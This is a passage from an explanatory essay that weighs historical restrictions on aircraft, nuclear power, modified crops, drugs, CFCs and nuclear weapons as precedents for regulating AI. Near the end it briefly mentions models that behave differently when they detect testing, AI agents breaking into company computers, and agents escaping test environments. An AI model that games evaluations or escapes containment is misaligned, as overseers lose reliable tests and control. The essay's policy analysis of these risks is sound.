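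The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest of the three cases because people had already died. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly forcing the aircraft's nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA also predicted that, without a redesign, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for Boeing's fix, which it expected by July 2019.

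The FAA's prediction of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, long enough to lose the aircraft, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The second crash came less than five months after the first. If the predicted crashes were spread evenly across aircraft and years, the chance of a crash in those months was about 1 percent.

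The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required each existing American aircraft to receive the design fix, and operators to complete new pilot training and maintenance before flying it again. The grounding paused deployment, but Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020.

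Fortune (2020) put Boeing's costs from the 737 MAX grounding at about $18 billion, excluding most of the lawsuits. At $11.8 million a life, the official American value for 2021, the grounding would have had to save about 1,500 people to justify that cost. If the fleet of 387 aircraft had kept flying during the 20-month grounding, about 13 people would have died at the crash rate the FAA had predicted, and about 1,000 at the rate seen between the two accidents. A rate based on one crash is unreliable, but the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 80, even though engineers had already identified the aircraft's fault. Both estimates fall short of 1,500 deaths, yet hardly anyone thinks the FAA should have let the aircraft fly. Passengers could take other planes, and they would probably have refused to board this one.

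### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A 1975 government study had estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation and that the worst accidents could kill thousands. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, and researchers have found no deaths that it clearly caused. Regulators responded with new requirements, including for plants already under construction.

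Those plants had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, which uses figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). These are overnight costs, which exclude interest, so the increase doesn't simply reflect more years of interest payments.

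Nuclear construction costs had been rising for years before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes a 190 percent rise among reactors started after 1967 and finished before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced 72 percent of one standard design's cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules explain only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, but some of the indirect expense may also come from regulation. The government database the paper used lists multiplying safety rules, constant redesign and rework among the causes.

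The data for comparing nuclear construction costs between countries are in dispute. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that costs fell steadily in South Korea, where a single utility designed, built and ran the plants, and concludes that nuclear power isn't bound to become more expensive. The institute favours nuclear power, and two of its staff wrote the study with Yip. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse them of cherry-picking data and including misleading figures from early experimental reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that South Korea has published little cost data that outsiders can verify.

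Where utilities didn't build nuclear plants, they mostly burned coal and gas, which kill people through air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen calculated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that the world's reactors had prevented about 1.84 million such deaths by 2009. The same study attributes about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013). So fossil fuels would have killed several hundred times as many people as the reactors did. The estimate of lives saved covers only plants that were built, so it doesn't measure how many people died because utilities didn't build more.

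Lang (2017) tried to estimate how many deaths nuclear power could have prevented if the falling costs and fast construction of its early years had continued until 2015. Nuclear power would then cost about a tenth of what it does, and he estimated that replacing coal and gas with it would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. The assumption is extreme, since few industries keep up their early progress for half a century. Lang also dates the change in trend to the late 1960s and the 1970s, mostly before Three Mile Island. But if safety rules were responsible for only a hundredth of the loss, they would still have led to as many as 95,000 deaths, far more than most estimates for Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident on record.

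Tighter scrutiny by regulators led to the shutdown of two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in 1985, and coal plants made up the missing electricity. In a 2017 paper, the economist Edson Severnini found that birth weights then fell in the most polluted counties.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for opponents of regulating AI, though they often blame one accident for a trend that had several causes. It shows that a rule can cause more harm than it prevents when people switch to something more dangerous, and that changing requirements halfway through construction is expensive. AI developers are less exposed to that expense because training a model takes months, while building a reactor takes many years. A legislature can apply a new rule only to the next model.

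### Modified crops and new drugs

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004. National governments blocked approvals, though no law required them to, and in June 1999 five of them announced that they would keep blocking them until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. Their citizens worried about health and about genes spreading to wild plants, but nobody offered a credible probability of a disaster or a clear idea of its size. The halt ended after the new rules took effect and the European Commission approved imports of a genetically modified sweetcorn.

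The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay". The panel said it knew of no authoritative ruling on precaution as a general principle. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it accepted that a government may require approval before sale. The EU lost because it refused to reach decisions under its own approval system. A country that paused AI approvals without a timetable might face a similar complaint.

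American officials put the lost maize exports at about $300 million a year. Farmers' losses are harder to establish. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in poor countries than in rich ones. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to health than other foods. European shoppers gained labels and a choice. But the industry did not recover after the halt ended, and two decades later European farmers were growing only one modified crop, a maize that the EU had approved in 1998.

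Opponents of AI regulation can fairly cite this as a temporary halt with lasting effects. It is weaker evidence about halts in general, because a hostile public would probably have kept the crops out of many shops anyway. It also has little bearing on dangers for which there is positive evidence, such as AI-assisted hacking.

The United States tightened its drug regulation after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market under existing safety law. In October 1962 Congress went further and required companies, with no end date, to prove that a new drug works before they sell it.

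The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's cost in a 1973 paper. He used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and found that it had cut the number by more than half, from about 40 a year to 16. Since he saw little improvement in the quality of the drugs that were still introduced, he judged that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

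In 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins questioned Peltzman's method, especially how he inferred a drug's value from how much doctors kept prescribing it. A doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years, because many patients get better anyway. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved before 1962 and found 1,051 ineffective. The number of new drugs also fell elsewhere. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the productivity of drug research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The law probably caused some of the American decline, but much less than Peltzman thought.

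Later evidence suggests that a government can speed up approvals while still requiring tests. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This precedent is useful for AI model approvals because a shortage of qualified testers could cause much of the delay.

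### Ozone and nuclear weapons

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected that uncontrolled use of CFCs would eventually cause more than three million additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed to stop using them entirely, and every country has now joined the protocol.

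The economics were unusually favourable. The agency estimated at the time that the agreement would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have exceeded $1.3 trillion. Supporters of an AI slowdown seldom have a case this strong, because their estimates of benefit depend on disputed probabilities and the cost could be far higher.

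The protocol also had features that are hard to copy. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell replacements. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to change over. When factories in eastern China resumed making a banned CFC, scientists detected it in the air from thousands of kilometres away, whereas secret AI training runs leave no such trace. In hindsight, the treaty's one clear fault is that many of the replacement chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments had to agree in 2016 to cut as well.

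The attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has a more disputed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep their weapons and bars the other members from acquiring any. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa, however, dismantled the six bombs it had built.

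Sceptics say that most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted a bomb, or gave up the idea because an ally protected them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for such motives in a 2016 study, and still found that membership made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No statistical method can fully separate the effect of a promise from the intentions of the government that makes it. But if the treaty kept even a few countries from pursuing nuclear weapons, it has been worth having, which supports the earlier point that partial compliance can reduce a risk.

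Enforcement has its own dangers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians believe the attack made Saddam Hussein's government more determined to build a nuclear weapon, in secret. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large hidden programme.

### The cases side by side

| Case | How likely the harm seemed | How large it could be | Restriction | What ended it | Gains and losses |
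|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Unknown | Possibly an epidemic | Certain experiments, July 1974 to February 1975; US guidelines from 1976 | Agreement on containment | Time to write rules; a few months of research |
| Gain-of-function research | 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year for an American accident | 4 to 80 million deaths | US funding, October 2014 to December 2017 | A new review procedure | More careful review; stalled experiments of unknown value |
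| Boeing 737 MAX | More than 15 crashes in 30 years | Over 2,900 deaths | Flights in the US, March 2019 to November 2020 | New software and pilot training | Between about ten and 1,000 lives; at least $18 billion |
| Nuclear power | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Thousands of deaths | Stricter safety rules after 1979 | Still in force | Safer plants; higher costs and more pollution, the rules' share disputed |
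| Modified crops in the EU | No credible figure | Unclear | New approvals, October 1998 to May 2004 | Rules on labelling and tracing | Consumer choice; lost exports and an industry that did not recover |
| US drug approval | Certain for some drugs | Over 10,000 children harmed by thalidomide | Sale without proof of effectiveness, since 1962 | Still in force; faster reviews since 1992 | Fewer useless drugs; fewer and later new ones |
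| Montreal Protocol | Very likely by the late 1980s | Over three million American deaths | CFCs and similar chemicals, since 1989 | Still in force | A recovering ozone layer; $21 billion in expected American costs |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Likely | Nuclear war | New nuclear-armed states, since 1970 | Still in force | Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared, for disputed reasons |

None of these restrictions stopped progress across a whole general-purpose technology. Berg's letter covered certain experiments, the FAA grounded one type of aircraft, and the Montreal Protocol at first covered only a few chemicals. The precedents that supporters cite are therefore better evidence for narrow rules, such as withdrawing a faulty model, than for an industry-wide slowdown. The precedents that opponents cite mostly concern rules that lasted for years with no clear way to lift them, and are weak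 evidence against a duty to report incidents.

### How AI compares in 2026

The restrictions that worked best could be enforced through a few organizations. Boeing made every 737 MAX, and the NIH paid for most American research on recombinant DNA. Rules about training AI would share this advantage, since a handful of companies train the leading models, but rules about using open-weight models would not. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the recombinant DNA researchers did.

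A restriction does less harm when people have a good substitute. Airlines had other aircraft, though not enough of them, and chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs. Patients waiting for a new drug may have no alternative. For most users, today's AI models are a fair substitute for next year's, but not for a patient who needs a cure that only a better model could help to find. A substitute can also be worse than what it replaces, as coal is when it replaces nuclear power. American AI rules would have a similar effect if they drove customers to foreign models with weaker safeguards.

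AI scores worst on having a clear test for lifting a restriction. The FAA knew which software had failed and could check whether Boeing had fixed it. The Asilomar scientists could at least measure how many weakened bacteria survived. Nobody can yet find the part of a neural network that makes an agent break into another company's computers, correct it, and show that the behaviour will not return. Evaluators can set tests for a conditional pause, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The gain-of-function pause is the closest match, since it ended with a review procedure but no agreement about the danger. The argument over how dangerous AI is could easily resume after a pause too.

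Visible harm makes people willing to accept a restriction. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, but had let it keep flying for three months after its own forecast of 2,900 deaths. By December 2026 AI had led to break-ins, a lawsuit and a steep rise in reported data leaks, but no disaster with hundreds of known victims. That is more visible harm than the biologists had to go on in 1974, but less than aviation regulators had in 2019. A government that waits for an AI disaster will find it easier to pass a law, but the first disaster may be far worse than a plane crash.

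Asilomar shows that people can act earlier when the sacrifice is small and they expect it to be temporary. Berg and Singer also concluded that rules made under uncertainty should change promptly as scientists learn more. The NIH has followed this principle for half a century. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes how the NIH relaxed its guidelines in some areas and strengthened them in others. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026). An AI law could require a similar review every year or two, so that a rule written for today's models does not last as long as some of the nuclear rules have.

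### Disasters that never happened and inventions that never came

Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the fears at Asilomar were "greatly overstated", but the halt may still have been justified. Suppose governments impose 20 precautions, each against a separate danger with a 5 percent chance of being real. On average, 19 will look unnecessary afterwards, but all 20 may have been worthwhile if the remaining danger would have been terrible. People who argue for a moderate probability of catastrophe should therefore expect most of their precautions to look unnecessary in hindsight. This doesn't excuse every failed forecast, though. If someone has warned of 100 such dangers and none has been real, they have probably warned too often.

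The losses are also hard to see. Thalidomide's victims could be identified, but nobody can identify a patient who died because a company never developed a drug. Officials can expect a public inquiry if they approve a dangerous product but usually hear nothing if they delay a good one, so regulators with the power to refuse approval have a reason to be too cautious. Politicians deciding whether to create that power have a reason not to be cautious enough, because voters rarely reward them for preventing an epidemic.

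Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a rule. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065. They could do this because the chemistry of ozone is well understood. Economists have used comparisons between countries for the same purpose, looking at drug research in America and Britain and nuclear costs in America and South Korea. Neither method works well for the worst harms from AI. There is no reliable model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, and comparing countries would reveal little because an epidemic or a runaway swarm of AI agents would reach those with strict rules as well as those with none.

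The choice of cases introduces another bias. People remember the technologies that were fought over, and debaters pick the examples that suit them. Rules that prevented accidents at little cost seldom become famous, and neither do restrictions that stifled an industry before anyone had heard of it. The share of successes in the table is therefore not a valid estimate of the chance that an AI rule will work.

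Near misses are the best partial remedy for the lack of evidence about safety. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, so investigators can study dangers that have not yet killed anyone. Reports of AI agents that escaped a test environment and did little damage could serve the same purpose. Inventions that were never made leave much less evidence, but a regulator could at least publish how long each approval takes and which projects developers say they have abandoned.
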